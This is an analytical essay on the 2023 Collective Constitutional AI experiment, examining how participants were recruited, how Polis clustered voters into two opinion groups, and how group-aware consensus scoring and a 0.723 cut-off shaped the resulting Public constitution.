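# Consensus and divisive statements in the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment

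## What was asked, of whom, and how the statements were gathered

Collective Constitutional AI was a 2023 experiment in which about a thousand adults in the United States proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. It was run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that seeks ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into a training document for a language model, then compared that model with an otherwise similar one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

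On 17 October 2023, Anthropic published a blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), with an unusually frank list of the judgement calls behind the project. Huang, Liao and colleagues presented the full paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in June 2024 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They concluded that participants mostly agreed on how a chatbot should behave, and took this as a sign of common ground that might reach across party lines. How reliable that conclusion is depends first on who voted and which statements they voted on.

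### Why ask the public for a constitution

Developers usually tune a language model by collecting human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, hands much of the comparing to another model that works from a written list of principles, the constitution. For each prompt in a collection, the model under training produces two answers, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Those choices train a preference model, which then supplies the reward. (Human comparisons still come in where helpfulness is concerned.)

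A principle is usually one sentence, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." That example comes from the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude in 2023, which the researchers called the Standard constitution. Anthropic employees had compiled its 58 principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, good practice in content moderation and proposals by other organisations. The Public constitution, drawn from the vote, has 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains both lists, one after the other.

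In *Claude's Constitution*, a post from earlier in 2023, Anthropic argued that plain-language principles are easy to specify, inspect and understand. Its own staff had written the principles, and the company conceded in the October post that this gave it an outsized role. In a policy memo that December, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic said more broadly that a small number of AI developers set the values of these systems and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in.

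For the Collective Intelligence Project, the experiment was one of a series of pilots that year, which it describes in *Alignment Assemblies*. It worked with OpenAI to ask Americans which risks of language models they most wanted measured, and with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs on the island's policy on generative AI. The question for the Anthropic pilot was what behavioural principles the public wants AI to follow. Constitutional AI suited that question, the organisation explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, because written principles steer the model directly. People with no technical training can write and vote on sentences, which can then go into the training with little change.

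### Polis and the people who set it up

The researchers collected the statements with Polis, an open-source web platform that dates from 2012 and became widely known through public consultations in Taiwan. Its makers call each vote a "conversation", although participants do not reply to one another. A participant sees one short statement at a time and clicks Agree, Disagree or Pass/Unsure. Participants can also write their own statements for others to vote on. The software then groups people who voted alike, and in this experiment it produced two groups. Conversations vary enormously in size, and a thousand people is a respectable turnout. Among the conversations collected in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), one by a German political movement drew 33,547 participants, while a series in the Netherlands ranged from 118 to 1,213.

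Anthropic and its partner had considered two tools similar to Polis, Remesh and All Our Ideas, without studying either systematically. All Our Ideas shows people two statements and asks which they prefer, so it yields a ranking. Polis asks about each statement alone, so a participant can agree with everything. The team argued about the choice until the launch and built an All Our Ideas prototype, which it abandoned at the last minute. They chose Polis because both organisations had worked with the Polis team before. That was a sensible reason to pick a tool, but it has nothing to do with which format better measures shared values.

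Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations in detail and argues that the software's developers, the participants and the convener all shape the result. The convener decides who is invited, which statements come first and which submissions stay in. *Living constitutions* (2026) similarly argues that whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value-laden choices that no public may have authorised. It traces this problem to constitution-making in general, where the authority needed to legitimate a founding cannot exist before the founding. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project could hardly have avoided making such choices, since somebody had to decide whom to invite first. The practical question is which of their choices could have changed the outcome, and in which direction.

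### Who got to vote

Anthropic considered finding participants by advertising on social media, writing opinion pieces in the press, asking its own contacts, or starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning and letting members refer others. Recruiting through affinity groups would have reached people with more reason than most to worry about biased systems, and Huang and colleagues note that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. But nobody could have presented the result as the view of Americans in general. The team settled on a sample of US adults as a manageable first step and hired the survey company PureSpectrum to recruit it.

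PureSpectrum balanced the final sample of 1,002 people by age, gender, income and geography. It did not balance the sample by race because the researchers relied on the company's demographic tracking tools, which did not cover race. This gap matters because participants voted on statements about racism, marginalised communities and historical injustice. Education and party affiliation are not on the list of balanced traits either. A sample that matches the country on four traits can still differ widely from it on another, and that trait may be the one that predicts how people vote on a statement about free speech.

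Huang and colleagues call the sample representative. Anthropic describes it better, as "roughly representative", in its comparison of the two constitutions and in its policy memo. In the paper's ethics statement, which is also more careful than its summary, Huang and colleagues say they do not strongly claim to have found the will of the US public as a whole. They chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid speaking for particular groups, so readers of the paper cannot tell whether, for example, older and younger participants agreed with each other.

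Before anyone could vote, they had to pass a screen of two multiple-choice questions. One asked which topics the person had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and offered generative AI alongside the economy, TikTok and the 2024 elections. The other asked which news articles the person had read in the last four months, with generative AI again one option among several. Only people who picked generative AI both times received an invitation. (In the main text of their paper Huang and colleagues write that they asked whether people had read about the subject *or* discussed it. Their appendix and the blog post both give the stricter rule, with the exact wording of the questions, so the stricter rule is almost certainly what they applied.)

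The researchers screened participants for familiarity with AI because pilot runs without the screen had produced a lot of unusable material, and attempts to educate participants about the topic had not helped. Anthropic quotes one submission that trails off with "I don't know if you're going on vacation but you know I". In its blog post, the company says that people were confused, while the paper's appendix describes the unscreened submissions as "spammy". Those are different problems. A representative sample ought to include people who have never heard of a chatbot, perhaps after a short explanation, but not people who click through surveys without reading them. A screen for familiarity with AI deliberately removes the uninformed, and it removes careless respondents only if they also happen to fail it.

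Huang and colleagues assume that the screen did not overly bias the result, citing a Pew Research Center survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. The inference is weak, because passing the screen required having both talked about generative AI and read news about it within the past month. The 58% is therefore closer to a ceiling on the share who could have passed than to an estimate of it. Their description of the screening gives no pass rate. The 1,002 participants thus represent Americans who were already following AI in 2023, balanced on four traits. Nothing published on the experiment shows whether such people agree with one another about chatbots more or less than the whole country would. They might agree more because they had been reading the same coverage, or less because people who follow a subject tend to form opinions about it.

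### What participants read first

Those who passed saw a page titled "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The researchers introduced themselves as a team of AI researchers with a new chatbot, like ChatGPT, Claude or Google Bard, that could provide information, write code and essays, and help with scientific research. They wanted it to behave in line with the public's values, since many people would use it. They promised that the votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab and that they would use the rules to instruct the chatbot directly. They did not identify themselves as Anthropic in the instructions.

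The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, advises conveners in *Prompt* that the opening text sets the frame, scope and tone of what people submit. Here the frame was rules for a conversational assistant. Questions about whether the company should build the assistant, who should profit from it or what to do about jobs would have been off topic, so the vote shows agreement only within that frame. Participants also saw no sample answers from a chatbot. Huang and colleagues list showing such answers among the improvements they would make, since people had no way to connect an abstract rule with what a model would do under it.

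The promise of influence can be assessed on the scale used in *Living constitutions*, which the planner Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969. It runs from sham participation, through "tokenism", where those in power consult people without binding themselves to the answer, up to real control by citizens. The experiment does not fit neatly into any one level. Anthropic trained a model on the results of the vote, which is more than consultation usually leads to, but the model was experimental, and the two organisations made every intermediate decision themselves.

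Participants could finish after voting on 40 statements. Voting on more was optional, and so was adding a statement. Ordinary Polis lets participants submit statements at any time, but the researchers changed the software so that participants first had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. Huang and colleagues report that this reduced duplicates and nonsense, which is plausible because participants had already seen what others had proposed. It also meant that everyone who wrote a statement had first seen the wording and subjects of existing ones, and that anyone who stopped before reaching the threshold could only vote on other people's statements. The published total was still 1,127 submissions, more than one per participant on average.

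### The 21 seed statements

Conveners of a Polis conversation write some opening statements, known as seeds, so that the first participants have something to vote on. *Seed Comments*, a page of Polis' documentation, advises covering both sides of the issue. Anthropic and its partner had another reason to use seeds, because in pilots without them people often misunderstood the task and proposed things outside its scope. The team wrote 21 seeds and tagged them as a rough check that the list covered a range of possible rules. Most seeds have more than one tag. The tag counts below are tallied from the list in the paper's appendix.

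| Tag | Seeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes desired behaviour | 11 | "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" |
| Avoids undesired behaviour | 9 | "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" |
| Potentially controversial | 8 | "The AI should act in support of democracy" |
| Inspired by the Standard constitution | 7 | "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" |
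| Specific to language models | 4 | "The AI shouldn't act like it has an identity like a human's" |
| Rights or respect | 3 | "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" |
| Existential risk | 3 | "The AI should be obedient to the user" |

Huang and colleagues describe the spread as relatively even. That is fair for the balance between encouraging and forbidding, and less so for the themes, where the controversial seeds outnumber those on existential risk by almost three to one. Some of the tagging is debatable. Support for democracy counts as potentially controversial, while a seed about balancing both sides of controversial political issues does not. But the team did follow the advice to seed both sides. One seed asks the AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the next asks it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective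 welfare. (Neither made it into the constitution.)

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seed statements steered the result, because 275 statements were in play by the end and only the first few voters would have been especially likely to see a seed. But the seeds may have had more influence than this suggests, since they were in circulation from the start and had the longest time to collect votes. Polis also doesn't show all statements equally often. According to the Computational Democracy Project, it selects them semi-randomly and gives priority to divisive ones, because a statement that everyone agrees on reveals little about how people group. The researchers tagged eight of the 21 seeds as potentially controversial, and if those did divide people, Polis could have kept favoring them long after the opening hours.

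The seed statements could also influence participants by giving them examples to imitate, and through the way the instructions described them. The seeds were meant to show people what a good statement looks like, and Anthropic credits them with eliciting useful ones, but examples that teach the form almost inevitably suggest some of the content too. In the instructions, the researchers described the rules on screen as "contributed by people like you", which was untrue of nearly every rule the earliest voters saw.

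The seed statements influenced at least one principle in the outcome. Anthropic's leading example of a public principle that resembles its own Standard constitution is the one about respecting "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". This is, word for word, one of the seven seed statements that the team had modelled on that constitution. Participants did endorse it, and their endorsement matters, but in this case the two documents resemble each other because the researchers supplied the wording. Running the vote again with different seeds would show how much the choice of seeds affects the result. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have chosen another set, but the experiment did not include a second run.

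### From 1,127 submissions to 275 statements

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or badly phrased. Much of this is routine. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* describes a commonly used protocol in which moderators also reject nonsense, duplicates, profanity and spam.

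Where it could, the team reworded statements rather than reject them. For example, the moderators changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." This barely changes the meaning, though it narrows the protection from everyone to users.

The moderators also applied two criteria specific to this project. They removed statements that were technically infeasible, and statements about what the product could do rather than the values it should hold. "The AI should be up to date with all current events" was reasonably removed on that ground, since training a model to prefer one answer over another cannot teach it the latest news. They also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record, because a training principle cannot settle who may use the system.

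The statement "The AI should report illegal activity" is a harder case. The researchers removed it because the model could not report anything to anyone, which was true of a text-only chatbot in 2023. But the statement also expresses a value, that the system owes something to the law even against the person using it, and people could plausibly disagree about that. A milder statement, that AI should be law-abiding, stayed in and passed. If moderation tended to remove stronger versions of ideas and keep milder ones, it would raise the measured level of agreement, even if no one intended that. One example cannot establish such a tendency. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree with its decisions, and it published the data from before and after processing, so readers can look for a pattern in the roughly 850 discarded statements.

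Duplicates probably made up a large part of the statements removed, but the researchers don't say how many were removed for each reason. Some duplicates remained. Among the statements that went on to scoring, the researchers later found ten variations on objectivity and lack of bias and a dozen or so on truthfulness and reliability, so the 275 statements contain fewer than 275 ideas.

### How thin the votes are

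Voting ended for each participant at 40 votes, so nobody would see all 275 statements. According to the published figures, participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, so the typical participant voted on about 12% of the statements.

This is normal for Polis. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes such vote tables as typically sparse, because most people vote on a small set of opinions. Gelauff likewise finds that participants have access to less than half of the statements. *Scale*, by Polis's maintainers at the Computational Democracy Project, identifies the number of statements as the tightest constraint on the method, whereas the number of participants can grow almost without limit. By that reasoning, heavy moderation had a statistical benefit that the researchers do not mention, because the same votes spread over all 1,127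 submissions would have averaged 34 per statement.

The votes average at most 139 per statement across 275 statements. Suppose 70% of 139 voters agree with a rule. If those voters were a random draw from the participants, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus eight percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a popular rule from an unpopular one, but not to rank two popular rules a few points apart. The margin is wider within each opinion group. The smaller group held about 35% of the voters, so its share of 139 votes is around 49, with a margin of about 13 points.

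The people who voted on a given statement were not a random sample. Because of how Polis distributes statements, a divisive one should collect more votes than one that everybody likes, so the rules with near-universal support, which are of most interest here, may have the fewest votes. Rules submitted late also had fewer people left to vote on them. Many statements could therefore have far fewer votes than the average of 139.

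### Counts that do not match

Some of the reported participation numbers are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues write that 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, "an average of 34 votes per person", but those totals give an average of about 38. The paper's figure of the two opinion groups shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, which makes 1,094, or 92 more than the sample. The paper also gives two counts of the statements participants submitted, 1,127 and 275, but the smaller is the number that remained after moderation. The other two discrepancies are harder to explain.

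| 38,252 votes divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,002 participants in the final sample | 38.2 |
| 1,094 people in the two opinion groups | 35.0 |
| 1,127 submitted statements | 33.9 |
| 275 statements after moderation | 139.1 |

The most likely explanation is that the published counts mix raw and cleaned data. Anthropic notes under its own version of the group figure that it shows the raw data, before invalid participants and comments were removed, and that the final numbers differ slightly. The paper's caption has no such note. If so, 1,094 people voted, the researchers discarded 92 of them as invalid, and the totals for votes and submissions date from before the cleaning. This inference fits the 1,094 well but the average of 34 votes per person only roughly, because 38,252 divided by 1,094 is 34.97, which gives 34 if the decimals are dropped and 35 if rounded. The raw pool may have been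 slightly larger than the two groups combined, which would lower the average. Or somebody may have divided by the number of statements instead of people, which gives 33.9. The data files that Anthropic released could settle the question.

The exclusions make little difference to judging the vote, but they all lower the average number of votes per statement. If the 92 people whose votes were discarded had voted about as often as everyone else, removing them took out about 3,200 votes and lowers the average from 139 to about 127. Excluding any votes on statements the moderators later removed would lower it further.

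## How voters were sorted into two opinion groups

A rule entered the Public constitution only if both opinion groups favoured it, so the result depends on how the groups were formed. Huang and colleagues used the standard Polis procedure, which groups people who voted alike and ignores what the statements mean. In *Polis* (2021), the software's makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explain the steps and are fairly open about the weaknesses.

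### From votes to a map

Polis starts with a table that has one row per participant and one column per statement. An Agree vote counts as +1, a Disagree as −1 and a Pass as 0. Where a participant never saw a statement, the cell is empty. Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes, because they would clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call the number seven "somewhat arbitrary". (The rule could also account for the odd published average of 34 votes per person. If between 15 and 47 people quit before their seventh vote, they would be missing from the 1,094 in the two groups but still count in the average.)

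The later steps need a full table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes on that statement. This is a common fix, but here the typical participant voted on about 12% of the statements, so roughly seven cells in eight hold an average instead of a vote. Two people who each voted on a random 34 of the 275 statements would have only about four in common. The method can still compare them because both overlap with hundreds of other voters. Small and colleagues compare this to how Netflix matches viewers with films, which also works from a few known tastes per person.

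Principal components analysis (PCA) then reduces each row to two numbers, which are the person's coordinates on the map. The first axis is a weighted sum of the person's votes, with a weight for each statement chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from one person to the next. The second axis is another weighted sum, chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. A statement on which everybody votes the same way gets a weight of zero, since it can't be used to distinguish one person from another.

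People with few votes land near the centre of this map because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for that, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number the person voted on. With 275 statements, this puts someone with 40 votes 2.6 times as far from the centre as before, and someone with 10 votes 5.2 times as far.

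Small and colleagues report that a bug in this correction made the software treat statements removed by moderators as if the person had voted on them. Moderators removed about 850 of the 1,127 submissions in the Anthropic experiment. With the bug, both factors would shrink to about 1.1, and people who stopped voting early would stay near the middle. Small and colleagues announced a fix for a later release, but Huang and colleagues do not say which version they ran.

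### From the map to groups

K-means clustering divides the points on the map into a chosen number of groups, K. It places K centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. Polis first does this with K set to 100, which makes the live map quicker to update. It then merges those small clusters into larger ones, with K set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

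Polis uses the silhouette coefficient to choose among the four results. A person's silhouette is *b* minus *a*, divided by the larger of the two, where *a* is their average distance to the other members of their own group and *b* is their average distance to the members of the nearest other group. It is close to 1 for someone deep inside a compact group and close to 0 for someone on a border. Polis chooses the K with the best overall silhouette, but it changes the display only after a new K has scored best four times in a row.

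### An invented example

Suppose six people vote on four statements (and ignore the seven-vote minimum). Cleo never sees the second statement.

| Voter | Refuse offensive jokes | Discuss any topic | Be honest | Keep answers short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cleo | +1 | *not seen* | +1 | 0 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Eli | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
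| Fay | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The other five votes on "Discuss any topic" average 0.2, so Cleo's empty cell becomes 0.2. PCA works with each vote's distance from its column average. The first axis is 0.75 times the first column minus 0.66 times the second, because those two columns move in opposite directions and account for most of the differences. This axis captures 69% of the variation. The second axis is the fourth column and captures another 27%. Honesty has no weight on either axis, although it is the one rule that all six people support.

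| Voter | First axis | Second axis | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1.54 | −1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | −1.28 | 1 | 2 |
| Eli | −1.28 | −1 | 2 |
| Fay | −1.28 | 0 | 2 |

Cleo's position was 0.75 before the correction for her missing vote. Starting with one centre at Ana and the other at Eli, k-means immediately converges on the groups in the table. These two groups have an average silhouette of 0.50, while the best division into three scores only 0.32, so Polis would report two groups.

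Cleo never saw the second statement, and her vote on it could have changed how clearly she fits her group. If she had disagreed with it, she would sit right between Ana and Ben, as a typical member of her group. If she had agreed, she would be a borderline case at 0.28 on the first axis, and k-means could put her in either group, depending on where the centres start. Participants in the real vote had around 240 unseen statements each, on average.

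The starting points can also affect which group everybody else ends up in. If the centres start at Ana and Ben, k-means can stop at a different split, with Ana, Cleo and Dev in one group and Ben, Eli and Fay in the other. These groups are about two and a half times as spread out. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the tightest groups.

### Two groups of 708 and 386

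The procedure sorted participants in the Anthropic experiment into two groups. The paper's figure shows 708 participants in Group A and 386 in Group B, or about 65% and 35%. These sizes most likely come from the data before cleaning. Huang and colleagues report in their blog post that participants largely agreed with one another, "though Polis did identify two separate opinion groups".

That "though" overstates what the two groups show. Polis tries two, three, four or five groups and never one, so it would have identified at least two whatever people thought. A good silhouette score doesn't prove that there is a gap between them either. If people were spread evenly along a line from one extreme to the other, k-means would cut the line in the middle, and the average silhouette would be about 0.63, against 0.59 for three groups. Polis would report two opinion groups even though there were no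 camps, and their score would be higher than that of the two real camps in the example above. Finding two groups is therefore compatible with both a public that has split in two and one whose opinions vary gradually.

Sometimes the groups match recognisable camps. Small and colleagues describe a 2015 Polis conversation in Taiwan about whether Uber should be legal, to which the organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and the general public. The 1,238 people who cast enough votes to be grouped split into one group for Uber and one against it. The first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, a steep drop that suggests one dispute dominated. Together, the two axes still left out over 70% of the variation. Huang and colleagues do not report the equivalent shares or the silhouette in their description of the method, so readers cannot compare the divide between groups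 A and B with the one over Uber.

### The statements that mark out each group

Polis describes a group by its most "representative" statements, meaning those on which its members voted most unlike everyone else. For a group *g*, a statement *c* and a vote *v* (Agree or Disagree), Small and colleagues define

$$R_v(g,c)=\frac{P_v(g,c)}{P_v(\bar g,c)},\qquad P_v(g,c)=\frac{1+N_v(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here *N* is the number of votes the group cast on the statement, *Nᵥ* is the number of those votes that were *v*, and *ḡ* is everyone outside the group. The added 1 and 2 pull the shares from small samples towards one half, so a single vote cannot produce a share of 0% or 100%. In the example, all three members of Ana's group want the AI to refuse offensive jokes, which gives (1+3)/(2+3) = 0.8. None of the other three do, which gives (1+0)/(2+3) = 0.2, so the ratio is 4. For the honesty statement,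 both shares are 0.8, so the ratio is 1 and the statement represents neither group.

Small and colleagues and Huang and colleagues call *R* an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of probabilities. For the jokes statement, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so *R* is 4. The corresponding odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which give an odds ratio of 16. Readers who treat *R* as an odds ratio will therefore misjudge how far apart the groups are.

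Polis multiplies the ratio by a test statistic that measures how confident one can be in the difference, so that statements with only a handful of votes do not top the list by chance. It looks first for statements that a group is unusually likely to agree with, and considers disagreement only if it finds none. A high ratio doesn't require broad support, so readers also need the raw percentages. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other agree with a statement, the ratio is 3, while 90% against 60% gives only 1.5.

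A figure in Huang and colleagues' paper shows the top five statements that differentiated the groups, each with bars for all participants, Group A and Group B. Green, red and grey mark the shares who agreed, disagreed and passed, and white marks the share who did not vote. The bars for A and B differ sharply because Polis picked these five from the whole list for how strongly they divided the groups. The five statements help describe the groups but are weak evidence of how far apart the two were on a typical statement.

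### Who the groups are

Huang and colleagues did not use demographic information in their analysis, and no published result links group A or B to a party, an age or an income. Calling the groups left and right is therefore conjecture, even though they failed to agree on a pair of statements about individual liberty and the common good.

The distinction matters because Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI "could potentially transcend partisan divides". Agreement between A and B supports this only if the two groups differ in their politics. If each group were half Democrats and half Republicans, and the two parties disagreed about a statement, about half of each group would agree with it and comparing A with B would show no difference. PCA would probably detect a partisan divide that ran through dozens of statements, but it could easily miss one that affected only a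 few.

The groups may also reflect habits of answering. Some people click Agree on most statements that sound reasonable, while others click it sparingly. When most statements are popular, as they were here, this habit can account for much of the variation between people, and PCA can't distinguish it from opinion. Group A might then consist largely of people who agree readily. This would be easy to check because, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, the data files that Polis produces list each participant's group, number of votes and number of Agree votes. If the two groups differed mainly in their share of Agree votes across all subjects, "left", "right" and any other labels based on values would be wrong.

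### How to test whether the groups are stable

Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so outsiders can examine the groups. The simplest check is to repeat the clustering many times on random subsets of, say, 80% of the participants and count how often the same two people end up together. The adjusted Rand index measures this agreement, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Repeating the clustering on random subsets of statements would be a stricter test, since it would show whether the split depends on a few seed statements that were there from the start.

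Because each person cast so few votes, a more informative test would be to hide a tenth of the votes, regroup people using the rest, and count how many change groups. The hidden votes would also allow a second check. If the groups reflect real differences of opinion, a person's group and a statement's overall popularity together should predict the hidden votes better than popularity alone.

The missing votes in the table are not random. Polis is more likely to show statements that separate people on the map or that many agree with, and less likely to show statements that many pass on. Because Polis favors popular statements as well as divisive ones, the rules with near-universal support do not necessarily have the fewest votes. Small and colleagues concede that their treatment of missing votes is "somewhat ad hoc" and rests on assumptions that this selection violates. A fair test would therefore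 simulate voters whose opinions vary smoothly, leave the same cells empty as in the real table, and run the whole procedure on the result. If the simulated voters split as cleanly as the real ones, the split gives no reason to believe that the real voters form two camps.

A different algorithm would also help. The Computational Democracy Project lists two among its possible analyses: UMAP, another way of drawing the map, and Leiden community detection, which links people who vote alike into a network and looks for densely connected parts. Leiden does not require the number of groups to be set in advance, so if it found roughly the same two, the case for them would be much stronger. Huang and colleagues leave comparing several methods and varying their own choices to future research.

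Some results would hold even if the groups were unstable. If 95% of all voters agree with a rule, about 86% of the smaller group would agree even if that group contained every dissenter. At 80% overall support, the same worst case leaves only 43% of the smaller group in favour. The most popular rules would therefore do well under almost any division of the voters, but a rule with more modest support could pass or fail depending on how voters were split between A and B.

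## How consensus was scored and where the cut-off was set

Once Polis had sorted the voters into groups A and B, Huang and colleagues gave every statement a single score and built the Public constitution from the top of the ranking. They used group-aware consensus (GAC), the standard Polis measure of agreement across groups. With two groups, it is the share of Group A that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of Group B that agrees. For any number of groups, the formula is

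$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here *s* is the statement, *G* is the set of opinion groups and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. The score is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, both agree with it.

A statement's score is the product of the estimated agreement rates in the two groups, so it runs from 0 to 1 and is never higher than the lower of the two rates. The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, so every statement above it had an estimated agreement rate of more than 72% in both groups. A statement could still pass if slightly more than a quarter of one group did not agree with it.

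### How a few votes become an agreement rate

The agreement rates come from the formula that Polis uses to find each group's representative statements. The formula adds one to the number of Agree votes and two to the total. Huang and colleagues adopt Small and colleagues' definition of GAC, so they presumably applied these additions too.

The additions affect a statement's score much more when it has few votes. If 90 voters in Group A and 49 in Group B all agree, the score is 0.97 instead of 1, so the highest score in the experiment, 0.96, is close to the maximum. If only six voters in A and three in B vote, and all agree, the score is 7/8 × 4/5 = 0.70, which misses the cut-off. A statement with 90 and 49 votes needs about 86% of the actual votes in each group to get in, but one with 13 and 7 votes needs about 93%. Late submissions with few votes therefore needed a higher share of agreement.

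The formula also treats Pass/Unsure much like Disagree, because a pass adds to the number of votes but not to the number of agreements. Suppose 84% of each group agree with a rule, 16% pass and nobody disagrees. The score is 0.71, which keeps the rule out of the constitution. That might be reasonable caution for a training document, but it makes the score a misleading measure of disagreement, since some people pass because they find a statement unclear.

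### Different votes, same score

The table shows the score at various levels of support, ignoring the small additions. The overall figures assume that Group A contains 65% of the voters.

| Agree in Group A | Agree in Group B | Agree overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 |
| 77% | 100% | 85% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 57% | 85% | 0.57 |
| 95% | 20% | 69% | 0.19 |
| 44% | 44% | 44% | 0.19 |
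| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |

Support of 85% in both groups gives a score almost exactly at the cut-off. Because the score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, a score of 0.19 can mean that one group strongly supports a statement and the other rejects it, or that both are lukewarm. Readers have to look up the two rates to tell whether the public rejected a statement or split over it.

The meaning of a score also depends on the number of groups. With three groups, a statement would need about 90% agreement in each to reach 0.723, and with five, the most that Polis considers, about 94%. A cut-off of 0.723 from this experiment therefore can't be compared with the same number from a conversation with four groups. The Computational Democracy Project warns in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score can also vary significantly with how the groups are drawn. If Polis had found a third group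 in the Anthropic experiment, nearly all the scores would have fallen, but the constitution would not have shrunk much, because the team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had enough.

### Dissent in the smaller group counts for more

In the table, three statements with the same 85% overall support score 0.57, 0.7225 and 0.77 because their dissenters are split differently between the two groups. Group B had about half as many members as Group A, so each member made up a larger share of the group, and one dissenting vote in B lowered the score nearly twice as much as one in A. A statement could meet the cut-off with 82% overall support if all the dissenters were in Group A, but it needed 85% if they were spread evenly and 90% if they were all in Group B.

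*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows an odd consequence of this, using groups that hold 70% and 30% of the voters. If 60% of each group approve a statement, the score is 0.36. If the whole smaller group approves but only 43% of the larger group does, overall approval is still 60%, but the score rises to 0.43. Most people would say the first case shows broader agreement. At this level of overall approval, the product is highest when both groups contribute the same number of supporters, which requires different approval rates because the groups differ in size.

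Remesh, one of the tools that Anthropic had considered, instead scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so for the same average approval across groups, even support scores highest. This score is also easier to explain to the public, because 0.80 means that at least 80% of every group approved. But it ignores the approval rate in the more favourable group, so a statement with 75% and 100% approval scores the same as one with 75% in both groups.

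Blair and colleagues object more fundamentally to scoring statements on a single division of the voters, because this may miss other important divides. They propose dividing the voters repeatedly, each time by whether they approve or disapprove of one other statement. The statement being scored does well if it has support on both sides of most of these divides. Applied to the Anthropic data, this method would show whether people who want the AI to be obedient and people who don't both want it to be honest. It would then repeat the check for divisions over free speech, historical injustice and every other subject that came up. This would test the claim that agreement might cross party lines far better than comparing groups A and B does.

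The obstacle is again the thin data. People voted on an average of about 35 of the 275 statements, so only around 18 people would have voted on any particular pair of statements, even if Polis had distributed them evenly. But the method averages over many pairs, and Blair and colleagues prove that the number of participants it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements. In their experiments on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, their measures were significantly more robust to missing votes than the Polis approach.

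### Where 0.723 came from

The team set the GAC cut-off by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's Standard constitution, not by choosing a score to serve as a standard of consensus. It counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution's 58 principles. Some principles combine several ideas, and some ideas recur; the word "harmless" alone appears six times. Two people also independently broke the public statements down into ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team then went down the GAC ranking until it had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

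Huang and colleagues give a technical reason for this. They did not modify their training algorithms, and they thought training was more likely to succeed if the new constitution was close to the old one in length and density of ideas. In their blog post, they add that they did not know how training would work with an "overly homogeneous and lengthy constitution". Matching the number of ideas also made the two resulting models easier to compare. These are good reasons in an experiment on training, but they have no bearing on how much agreement should count as consensus.

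The vote therefore did not determine the number of ideas in the Public constitution. A public that agreed on nearly everything and one that agreed on very little would both have ended up with 95 ideas, as long as they submitted enough of them. The height of the cut-off, however, is evidence of agreement on the rules that were included. If the 95th idea had scored only 0.30, the document would have included rules that many people disliked. Instead, each of the 95 ideas had the estimated support of more than 72% of each group.

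How many ideas a statement contains is also a matter of judgement. "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful" could count as one idea or three. Counting more finely would have given higher totals for both the Standard constitution and the public statements, so the two effects partly cancel out. They would cancel completely only if both documents were equally dense, and Huang and colleagues describe the Standard principles as denser and wordier than the public statements.

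The cut-off applied to the product of the two groups' scores. In the blog post, the team writes that it kept all the statements that "passed a threshold of consensus within both groups", which readers could easily take to mean that each group had its own threshold. Every included statement scored at least 72% in each group, but a statement could score 80% in both and still miss the cut-off, since 0.8 × 0.8 is only 0.64.

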